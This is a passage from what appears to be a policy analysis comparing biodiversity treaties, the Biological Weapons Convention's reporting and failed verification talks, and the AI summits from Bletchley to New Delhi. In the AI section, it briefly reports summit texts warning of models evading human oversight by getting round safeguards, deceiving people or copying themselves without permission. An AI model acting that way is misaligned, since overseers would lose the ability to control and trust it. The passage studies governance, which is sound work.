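Developing countries with many species saw the guidelines as only a first step. In September of the same year, the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg called for countries to negotiate "an international regime" on benefit-sharing within the Convention. The summit's plan was itself non-binding, and the word "regime" left open whether the outcome would be binding. The Conference of the Parties turned the call into a negotiating mandate in 2004 and in 2006 set a deadline of 2010.

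The change is clearest in the duty of the country where a company or university uses the resource. The later version of that duty is in Articles 15 and 17 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources*.

| | Bonn Guidelines, 2002 | Nagoya Protocol, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Countries with users under their jurisdiction | Each party |
| Verb | "Should" take measures; "could consider" a list of examples | "Shall" take measures |
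| What they do | Support compliance with the provider country's consent and terms | Provide that resources used on their territory were obtained with consent and agreed terms; act against breaches; designate at least one checkpoint |
| By when | No date | From the protocol's entry into force for that party |
| Who checks | Nobody | National checkpoints; reports to the other parties; a compliance committee |

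By the time negotiators began to argue over the treaty, the guidelines had familiarized them with the terms, the two-step logic of consent and contract, and the idea that user countries had responsibilities. They still disputed how far those responsibilities would reach. Provider countries wanted patent offices to serve as checkpoints, but the final text lets each party choose its own. They also wanted the protocol to cover samples taken before it existed, but did not get this.

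Delegates in Nagoya were still disputing parts of the protocol on the last scheduled day, when the Japanese presidency offered a compromise text. They accepted it, much as ministers accepted the last draft on the Internet in December 2025, and adopted it together with new global targets for protecting nature and a plan for raising money. Brazil and other developing countries had refused to accept the targets without the protocol. Linking the two helped because each side wanted something the other could grant, whereas linking two subjects in the cloning talks had undone the agreed ban.

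The protocol entered into force in October 2014, and about 140 parties have joined. The duty it places on user countries applies only where the provider country has enacted its own access rules, and many have not. The European Union passed a regulation in 2014 that makes users "exercise due diligence" and keep records of where their samples came from, and this is the rule that binds European laboratories in practice.

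### Genetic data and the Cali Fund

While governments were ratifying the Nagoya Protocol, researchers were finding less need for physical samples because they could copy an organism's genome sequence from a public database. Diplomats call such data digital sequence information. Developing countries argued that its benefits should be shared like those of the organism itself. Many richer governments answered that the protocol covers physical material, and that requiring permits for data would obstruct open science. Some countries legislated before the dispute was settled. Brazil's 2015 law covers genetic information as well as samples and generally charges 1% of net revenue from the resulting products.

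In Cali, Colombia, in 2024, the conference agreed on a fund. Companies above a certain size in sectors such as medicines, cosmetics, plant breeding and biotechnology "should" pay in 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue if they use such data. The rates are indicative, and the decision only invites governments to adopt measures that encourage payment. The wording has gone back from the "shall" of the Nagoya duty to "should", and it now applies to companies, which were not parties to the decision, instead of states.

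Early papers had mentioned a billion dollars a year for the fund. UNDP, the UN's development agency, keeps the fund's accounts, and its *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) shows one contribution of $1,000 by the end of 2025, plus $7 in interest and minus $10 in fees. By 20 October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Three small firms had paid, Prozomix and TierraViva AI from Britain and E-BIOM from Belgium, and two others had pledged $3,571.

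Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had passed a law to encourage contributions, or was discussing one. Firms also fear paying twice, once to the fund and again under national laws. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to find medicines. Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure. That is fair, since the fund is less than two years old, but nothing in its design gives a reluctant company a reason to pay before its competitors do.

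Governments had a chance to change this at the conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The COP17 President's letter to delegations, *Ministerial Consultation*, lists what was still in dispute near the end. Ministers had to say whether companies should calculate payments on all their revenue or only on revenue from products that use the data, and whether the fund should start issuing certificates before the rules were complete. A certificate would show that a company had paid and might protect it from being charged again.

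The president's draft decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirms the indicative rates, supports certificates on a trial basis and sends most other questions to a new working group that will report in 2028. It sets out a detailed formula for dividing the money, with half for the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities, but allows no early payments until the fund holds $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan.

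### Why these promises hardened

The built-in mandate is the usual explanation, and it explains a good deal. After 1995 the biosafety negotiators could no longer question whether there should be a protocol, and their failure to agree in 1999 did not end the process. But other mandates have produced no result. Article 14(2) of the Convention says the conference "shall examine" liability for damage to biodiversity in general, and more than thirty years later there is no treaty on it. Article 10 of the Nagoya Protocol repeats the formula of Article 19(3) almost word for word: parties "shall consider the need for and modalities of" a global mechanism for benefit-sharing where nobody can give consent. The parties have been considering this since 2010, but the Cali Fund was set up under the parent Convention, and the protocol's parties only took note of it.

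The standing conference mattered in a similar way. It has met about every two years, now alongside the members of both protocols, and in 2026 it produced nearly 50 decisions, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). A missed deadline therefore delays work on a subject by about two years instead of ending it. The 2005 cloning declaration had no such conference where states could develop it further. But the same conference also produced the Cali Fund, so regular meetings do not by themselves make promises more binding.

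The interests of the states that wanted a rule seem to explain more of the difference. Many states imported modified seed, and they controlled their own ports. The European Commission (2000), proposing that the Union sign the Cartagena Protocol, treated it as a measure that affects international trade, and the exporters cared about access to markets. Countries rich in species controlled the collection of samples and could close their forests to researchers. In both cases the states asking for a rule could withhold something if they did not get one. Provider countries have much less to withhold with sequence data, because the databases are open and the data have already been copied. They too had the mandate and the conference, in Cali, but they had little leverage and obtained only an appeal.

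### The cost in time and in members

The Cartagena Protocol entered into force in 2003, eleven years after Article 19(3). In 1992 no farmer outside China grew a modified crop commercially. By 2003 farmers were growing them on about 68 million hectares, according to ISAAA, which promotes the technology. The benefit-sharing promise took 22 years to become an enforceable duty in user countries, and in that time some use of genetic resources shifted from stored physical samples to sequence data.

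The United States, Argentina and Canada, which had about 57% of the world's area of modified crops in 2019 by ISAAA's figures, also stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the Convention in Rio, partly over its treatment of biotechnology and patents. President Clinton signed it in 1993, but the full Senate never voted on it, and only parties to the Convention can join its protocols. Argentina and Canada signed the Cartagena Protocol without ratifying it, and Australia did not sign.

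In Dubai in 2012 the majority kept its disputed sentences, and the objectors stayed out. Most of the objectors in Montreal also stayed out, even though the majority had given up its demands on grain. The protocol needed consensus and would not have been adopted without this concession, and Brazil, the second-largest grower, did join. But importing countries accepted a weaker text partly to suit governments that never became bound by it.

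The absence also had legal consequences. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a World Trade Organization case against Europe's delays in approving modified crops. The European Union asked the panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account. The panel declined in its 2006 report because the protocol did not bind the countries that had brought the case, and it found that Europe had broken trade rules by unduly delaying approvals.

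The protocol still affects American exporters through the laws of importing countries. Kenya passed a biosafety act in 2009 to carry out its obligations under the protocol. A US company that wants to sell modified maize seed there has to apply to the Kenyan regulator, submit a risk assessment and wait for a decision, as a Brazilian company would.

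## Biological weapons: yearly reports agreed, inspection refused

Kenyan officials can stop a shipment of modified seed at the port, but they cannot stop another government from developing a biological weapon in secret. A ban on such weapons therefore depends on some way of checking what happens inside other countries, and the states that banned them have never agreed on one.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, commits its parties never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins as weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons and had 189 parties in September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit is the nearest thing the treaty has to a secretariat.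 Its four staff in Geneva organise meetings and collect paperwork. The later ban on chemical weapons, by contrast, has an international organisation that inspects factories.

A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia made the first formal complaint in October 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

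The Soviet Union ran a vast secret germ weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992.

About every five years the parties hold a review conference, where they decide by consensus. In its final declaration they interpret the treaty and can add undertakings that they call politically binding but that create no legal duty.

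### Yearly reports and who reads them

At the second review conference, in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about their work in biology. In 1991 they widened the exchange from four subjects to eight, adding national laws, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. They trimmed the forms slightly in 2011.

| Question | Yearly reports |
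|---|---|
| Who acts | Every party |
| What they do | Fill in six forms, on laboratories and biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past programmes and vaccine plants |
| By when | 15 April, for the previous calendar year |
| Who checks | Nobody; the support unit counts the reports and passes them on |

The promise specifies an actor, an act and a date, which makes it more precise than any of the eleven cyber norms. The deadline is not strict, however, because the support unit accepts reports "at any time" under its guidance, *How to submit*. The parties also disagree about whether they have to report. In 1986 they wrote that they "are to implement" the exchange, but later conferences have only urged or called on governments to take part.

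Before 2021, no more than half of the parties reported in any year. The number reached 106 in 2023 and a record 113, about 60% of the parties, in 2024, according to *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) by Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty's meetings since 2006. By 12 September 2025, reports for that year had come from 108 parties, or 57%, and the support unit expected a new record.

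In August 2025 the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, told the parties that 67 governments had met that year's deadline, compared with 39 in 2020, and that the number of governments that had never reported had fallen from 62 to 35. His remarks appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The unit had run 55 training events since 2022 and opened a simpler online portal in 2024. Both probably helped, since many officials lack the knowledge to fill in the forms or the authority to demand information from other ministries. But reporting had been rising since about 2018, so they cannot be the whole cause.

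Few governments seem to use the reports. In a poll of about 60 national officials at a 2024 workshop, 59% said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports, and only 7% said they did so regularly. The public could not read 65% of the reports sent in 2025, which were open only to other parties. Feakes reminded the parties that the reports are no substitute for verification, and *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, a journal article, concludes that they have made no meaningful difference to confidence that states are complying. The reports have produced at least one important admission. In 1992 Russia used the form on past programmes to acknowledge the Soviet programme, although Western governments thought the account incomplete.

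CBW Events points out that simpler forms would lead more governments to report but give readers less information, while more demanding forms might produce fewer but more useful reports.

### The protocol of 2001

The Soviet admission and the discovery of Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the case for inspection. Government experts assessed 21 possible methods of checking in 1992 and 1993. In September 1994 a special conference of the parties created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. Its mandate was built in, like the one that led to the Cartagena Protocol, but covered only "possible" verification measures.

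Progress was slow. In March 1997, more than two years into the talks, the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) reported that even the structure of the instrument needed further discussion. Four years later its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced a draft full of disputed brackets with a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required or created the following:

- Each party would declare its biological defence programme, its highest-security laboratories, and certain other sites, such as vaccine plants.
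- Staff of a new international organisation would make short visits, with advance notice, to declared sites chosen at random. The host would control what they saw.
- Parties could ask for an investigation of a suspicious site or of an alleged attack, subject to the organisation's executive council.
- Governments would get help with disease control and other peaceful uses of biology.

On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He gave three main reasons.

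Mahley's central objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a government with a secret plant would not declare it. Supporters replied that no system could prove compliance, but that random visits would make it riskier to hide weapons work inside a legitimate factory, and investigations could reach undeclared sites. They added that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits. Iraq's case gives some support to both sides. UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol offered, yet took four years to get Iraq to admit, in 1995, that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded partly by tracing imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraq's hospitals could use.

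The United States also argued that visits would expose company secrets and defence work. Supporters answered that hosts would control access and that trial visits in Britain and elsewhere had protected confidential information. The American chemical industry had accepted more intrusive inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which the United States ratified in 1997. The comparison is imperfect because one vial of an engineered microbe may contain most of what a competitor wants to know. The worry about defence work became easier to understand in September 2001, when *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials called these projects defensive. The protocol would have required the United States to declare at least part of its defence programme.

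Mahley's remaining concern was export controls. The United States belonged to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate licences for exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Iran and other developing countries argued that such controls violated Article X of the Convention, in which the parties promise the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes. American officials feared that the protocol would strengthen that argument. Supporters replied that the text left export decisions to each government, and that European members of the Australia Group were ready to accept it. This was probably the weakest of the three objections, but the dispute continued after the protocol failed. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that, without a protocol, each party decides for itself what the article requires.

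The group ended its August session without agreeing even on a report. In December, on the last day of the fifth review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. Other parties refused, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, it agreed on little more than a programme of annual meetings. The 1994 mandate still exists because there was no consensus to end it, but nobody has used it since 2001.

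### A working group that proposes another

In December 2022 the ninth review conference created a working group to strengthen the Convention. Verification is one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, and its mandate expires at the end of 2026.

The chair of the BWC Working Group, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, set out the group's likely results in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October. He proposed offering more training on the yearly reports, letting struggling governments send partial reports as an interim step, and reviewing the forms every five years. The support unit would grow from four people to seven, and two new bodies would advise on science and arrange help for poorer countries.

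The main proposal on verification is another working group. It would look at inspections, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate alleged breaches and a possible permanent organisation. It too would work by consensus, and would report to the review conference due in 2032.

| Year | Body | Task on verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Expert group | Assess methods from a scientific and technical standpoint | Report on 21 methods in 1993 |
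| 1994 | Ad Hoc Group | Draft proposals for a legally binding instrument | Halted in 2001 |
| 2022 | Working group | Develop measures, "including possible legally-binding measures" | Draft report, not yet adopted |
| 2025 | Proposed new group | Develop measures "with a view to establishing" them, possibly legally binding | Would report by 2032 |

The wording has weakened since 1994, when the parties said they intended to produce a binding instrument. The latest proposal specifies who would report and by when, much as the 2025 Internet text does for its task force on digital finance, but it would not require any government to open a laboratory to inspectors.

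Even this has been hard to agree on. The December 2025 session ended with about half of the draft agreed and no final report, and another in February 2026 made only modest progress. At the latest session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates had still settled almost all the sub-paragraphs on what the new group would discuss by the last day, with a compromise that borrowed wording from the treaty's ban.

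CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that 93.5% of the whole text was then agreed, formally or informally. That figure overstates the progress, because the chair had set aside some of the hardest questions, including whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus. The agreement is also provisional, because no state has to stand by any paragraph if the report as a whole fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference will be in 2027.

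### Broad membership or one refusal

There are two competing explanations for why the protocol negotiations collapsed in 2001. One is that the treaty had too many members with too many interests to produce a strong protocol, whatever any single government did. The other is that the United States stopped a text that most of the others would have accepted. Evidence that many states weakened the draft until all could sign it would support the first explanation, while evidence that the outcome depended on a single decision would support the second.

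Between 1995 and 2001, several governments weakened the draft inspection protocol. Those with large drug industries, including the United States, cut back its provisions for visits, while China and others wanted a high bar for investigations. But the talks collapsed because the United States rejected the draft. In the days before the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced this, about 50 states had supported finishing the talks on the basis of the chair's text. The United States also ruled out any amended version, so further dilution could not have won it over.

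The Chemical Weapons Convention also suggests that broad participation alone does not explain the lack of inspections for biological weapons. It has 193 parties, more than the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has an inspectorate. About forty states negotiated it by consensus before opening it to everyone, and the United States supported it. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for, because an army needs them by the tonne, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of American support.

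Other countries might have blocked the chair's text even if the United States had accepted it. In the spring of 2001, China, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and a few others objected to treating it as the basis for agreement. After the American decision in July, they no longer had to choose whether to accept it.

The consensus rule connects the two explanations. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) argues that without the rule the group could have continued, as several delegations wanted. Other states had brought the Cartagena Protocol into force without American membership, and they could have tried to do the same here by negotiating outside the Convention, as governments had done for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. But the United States was a pivotal party, in Underdal's terms. It had the largest biotechnology industry and biological defence programme, and the other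 states probably did not go ahead because a protocol without American membership would have left out much of what it was meant to cover.

The current talks help to test how much depended on the United States. It joined the consensus for the 2022 working group, and in September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that it would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that China called for a binding protocol with verification two months later. Agreement should have become much easier if American refusal had been the only obstacle, but most of the recent objections have come from Russia and Iran. Because of a dispute over observers, Russia has limited the annual meetings of all parties to procedural matters since 2022. At the December 2025 meeting, CBW Events counted about a dozen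 speakers, none of whom explicitly supported Russia. In the working group that month, Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had agreed with it. Iran is hardly a pivotal party in biotechnology, but the consensus rule lets it hold up the report just as the United States could.

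## The AI summits from Bletchley in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026

A reluctant government has less power at the summits on artificial intelligence, which began in November 2023, than in the talks on biological weapons. The host drafts a statement, consults other governments on the wording and invites them to sign. A government that dislikes the result can decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025, but the others can still do so. The statements have nevertheless lost most of what they once contained about dangerous AI. In 2023, 28 countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In 2026, 90 countries endorsed a text that does not contain the word "risk".

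### The texts side by side

The official copies of the four summit texts come from different governments. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which includes a separate statement by ministers. The copy for Paris is a release by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and India's Ministry of External Affairs published the New Delhi text (2026).

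| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 19 February 2026, released on 21 February |
| Host | Britain | South Korea, with Britain | France, with India | India |
| Signers | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |
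| US, China, UK | All three | US and UK; not China | China only | All three |
| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 22, in the ministers' statement | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that evade human oversight | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nearest thing to an operative commitment | Support a research network on frontier AI safety | Propose thresholds for severe risk | Start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | None |
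| Deadline | Next meeting in 2024 | Before the Paris summit | None | None |

No government agreed at any of the four summits to let anybody check what it did afterwards.

Counts of signers differ, partly because governments kept joining after the summits closed. Canada's list for Paris is dated 12 February 2025, the day after the summit, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories. For New Delhi, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from the news agency IANS, gives 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. By 31 May the Indian ministry's list had 92 entries, including two organisations: the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set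 of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, gives 92 countries plus those two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

### Bletchley: a strong warning and weak promises

Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. They wrote that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse of the most capable models, or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An AI system might, for example, pursue something its makers did not intend, and people might struggle to stop it. Governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

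The agreement of the United States and China to the Bletchley Declaration was notable because they seldom sign a joint text about a technology in which they compete. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the declaration a landmark, but it requires little of its signers. They "resolve" to work together, to intensify their cooperation and to support an international network of research. Five clauses include "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", including the central one, in which governments will "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The only date given is for the next summit. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, a description of a danger is shallow, however alarming it is, because it doesn't require any government to change what it does.

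A smaller group of states took the more practical step on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to discuss how they could work together on testing. Singh and colleagues describe the result as an agreement on state-led testing of new models before their release. China was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

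### The Seoul deadline

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries went further than the ten leaders had the day before. The leaders wrote mainly of safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and supported cooperation among government institutes that study AI safety. The ministers' group, which did not include China, Brazil or Ireland, described two kinds of severe risk in some detail. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group build chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

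The ministers then made the most specific promise of the series. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe if not mitigated, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. Such thresholds would let a regulator state in advance which test results should stop a release. The ministers made this promise "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the next summit, in France.

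This comes close to an operative commitment, since it has actors, an act and a date. But the ministers only "plan to collaborate", and proposals "for consideration" need not lead to anything. No ministry was assigned the first draft, so each of the 28 signers could wait for the others.

The statement from the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, contains no thresholds, no list of dangerous capabilities and no new date for producing either. The signers commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", chiefly the safety promises that 16 companies had made in Seoul. If any of the ministries worked on proposals, the statement includes none of that work.

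In the paragraph before the one on thresholds, the Seoul ministers looked forward to the final version of a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, also due before the French summit. The report came out on time, on 29 January 2025. It had a chair, a secretariat and a government that paid for it, and its experts did not need ministers to approve their findings. The thresholds had none of these advantages, and they might have been used against a country's own companies.

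The biosafety negotiators also missed deadlines, but the same parties met again about two years later with the unfinished item on their agenda. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host writes a new agenda. France signed the promise in Seoul but did not put it before the summit it hosted.

### The Paris draft and two refusals

The final Paris text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. (The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is a different text.) The AI policy newsletter Transformer published a draft dated 30 January 2025 in *Leaked*. The final statement matches the draft almost word for word, but fills in the number of participating countries and spells out an abbreviation.

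One sentence did change between drafts. In the January draft, signers take note of discussions on AI governance in international bodies. In the version that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), they claim instead to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final text restores the January sentence. The February version also has a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, which is missing from the text Canada released. Neither change affects safety, so France had settled what to leave out at least eleven days before the summit.

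Much of the statement reports things already done. Unnamed "founding members" have launched a platform for AI in the public interest, and participants have discussed AI and energy. They welcome an observatory on AI's energy use and recognise a need for similar observatories on jobs. The only mention of risk concerns "information integrity", meaning false or manipulated content. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, but Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward".

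The signers did reaffirm the Global Digital Compact's promise to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. The General Assembly set up both soon afterward, in August 2025.

Britain and the United States refused to sign, for opposite reasons. According to Singh and colleagues, the British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The US government gave no immediate explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit suggested one. He warned that excessive regulation in Europe could hold back innovation and urged governments to talk about opportunities.

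Britain's reason for not endorsing the Paris text is hard to accept in full, because a year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains less on global governance and nothing specific on national security. Before the Paris summit, Bradley had argued that if the United States declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. The published record does not show whether this decided the matter, but Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, declining the Paris text and endorsing the New Delhi one.

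### New Delhi: ten times "voluntary"

India organised its declaration around seven subjects. Under each one, governments acknowledge something that a working group had prepared.

| Subject | What governments acknowledge | How |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note of"; voluntary and non-binding |
| Growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | "Take note of"; voluntary |
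| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and benchmarks | "Recognize the development of"; voluntary and non-binding |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note of"; voluntary |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "Take note of the development of"; voluntary |
| Skills | Principles for reskilling and a guide to workforce development | "Take note of"; the principles are voluntary |
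| Efficiency | Guiding principles and a guide to resilient infrastructure | "Recognize" and "take note of"; the principles are voluntary |

In about two pages, the text uses "voluntary" ten times, "take note of", which implies no approval, six times, and "non-binding" three times. Its firmest wording is in the preamble, where participants "will work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", a promise that a government could claim to have kept without doing anything.

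The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk". Singh and colleagues count 15 references to safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. One sentence seems to preserve a trace of the old language. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence replaces "risks" with "security aspects", omits the actions to address them, and uses "important" instead of "especially urgent".

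#### When the wording was set

The European Commission told member states in mid-January 2026 that it intended to enter talks on a declaration (Council of the EU, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). Their delegates received a draft, already marked "revised", on 10 February (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). It differs from the final text only in small language corrections, such as the spelling of "complementarity". Three days later governments received the same wording for endorsement (Council of the EU, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026), so the substance was fixed before any minister arrived.

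No draft earlier than that of 10 February appears to be public, so the most important negotiations can be traced only indirectly. Singh and colleagues report that the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools for developing countries. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that the name became "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. This happened before the 10 February draft, which already has the new name. DGA Group also points out that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's own speech, is missing from the text. It attributes such softening to external pressure but does not identify who applied it.

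At the end of the summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, postponed publication of the statement by a day to gather more signatures. He said there was "huge consensus" and "we are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatures and hoped to pass 80.

### Why the warnings disappeared

#### More signers

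The number of countries rose from 28 to 90 as the warnings faded, as the trade-off between breadth and depth would predict. But the Bletchley declaration is evidence against this as a full explanation. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and both governments accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023. All but two of the 28 Bletchley countries (Nigeria and Türkiye) later endorsed the New Delhi text. Most of the governments that had warned about control in 2023 thus accepted a text that did not mention it in 2026, and there is no public sign that any newcomer had asked for the omission. Seoul also doesn't fit the trade-off, since 27 ministers wrote more about severe risk there than ten leaders did.

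Breadth probably also mattered as a goal. A host that wants as many signatories as possible has a reason to remove anything that might discourage a country from signing, even before anyone objects. India's delay to gain more signatures fits this explanation. France doesn't fit it, because it kept wording that it must have known could lead the United States not to sign.

#### The host's agenda

Each host named its summit after its own aim, which was "safety" in Britain, "action" in France and "impact" in India. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes every edition as a tussle between the host country's aims and the AI industry's, in which the original focus on safety has been diluted. Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer, and the French draft omitted them. India's priorities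 were also public before the negotiations. On 1 January 2026, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) described the country's plans as focused on inclusion and rooted in Indian culture.

The drafts support this explanation. In both Paris and New Delhi, governments signed almost the same text that had circulated before the summit, so whoever wrote the first version had most of the power, and most governments had little influence in the final days. But an Indian agenda does not easily explain why "inclusivity" disappeared, or why the summit dropped the name its own working group had chosen for the collection of testing tools.

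#### A new American government

President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, ten days before the date on the leaked Paris draft. The draft used many terms the new administration disliked, including "inclusive", "sustainable" and "gender equality", so France did not write it to please Washington. But the change of government helps explain why nobody revived the Seoul promise on thresholds, since the United States had been one of its most important signers.

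The New Delhi declaration dropped the Paris text's references to "inclusive", "sustainable", "human rights", "gender equality" and "governance", along with any mention of the United Nations. Two months earlier, the US government had rejected references to gender, climate and the UN's development goals in the Internet negotiations. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls it striking that the declaration does not mention the new UN panel or the UN dialogue on AI, which was due to meet in Geneva that July. The Paris signers, which did not include the United States, had endorsed both.

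Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (eNCA, 2026). The United States still endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the references to voluntary and non-binding frameworks made this possible, and that the administration may be open to soft cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. No document shows American negotiators asking for particular deletions, but the missing words match their known objections better than they match India's interests.

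#### What developing countries wanted

Many governments care more about getting access to AI than about the dangers of models they do not build. Brookings attributes the turn towards wider use of AI to a fear of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. That fear explains what governments added in New Delhi much better than what they removed, because a declaration can address both access and loss of control. The Seoul ministers covered severe risks and the digital divide in one document, which India, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Rwanda all signed. The Bletchley text also included help for developing countries.

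The host's agenda therefore best explains the outcome in Paris. For New Delhi, the most likely explanation is a combination of India's interest in development and in a long list of signers, and American objections to safety language and international bodies. This is less certain because the earlier drafts that could confirm or refute it have not been published.

### The case for a wider agenda

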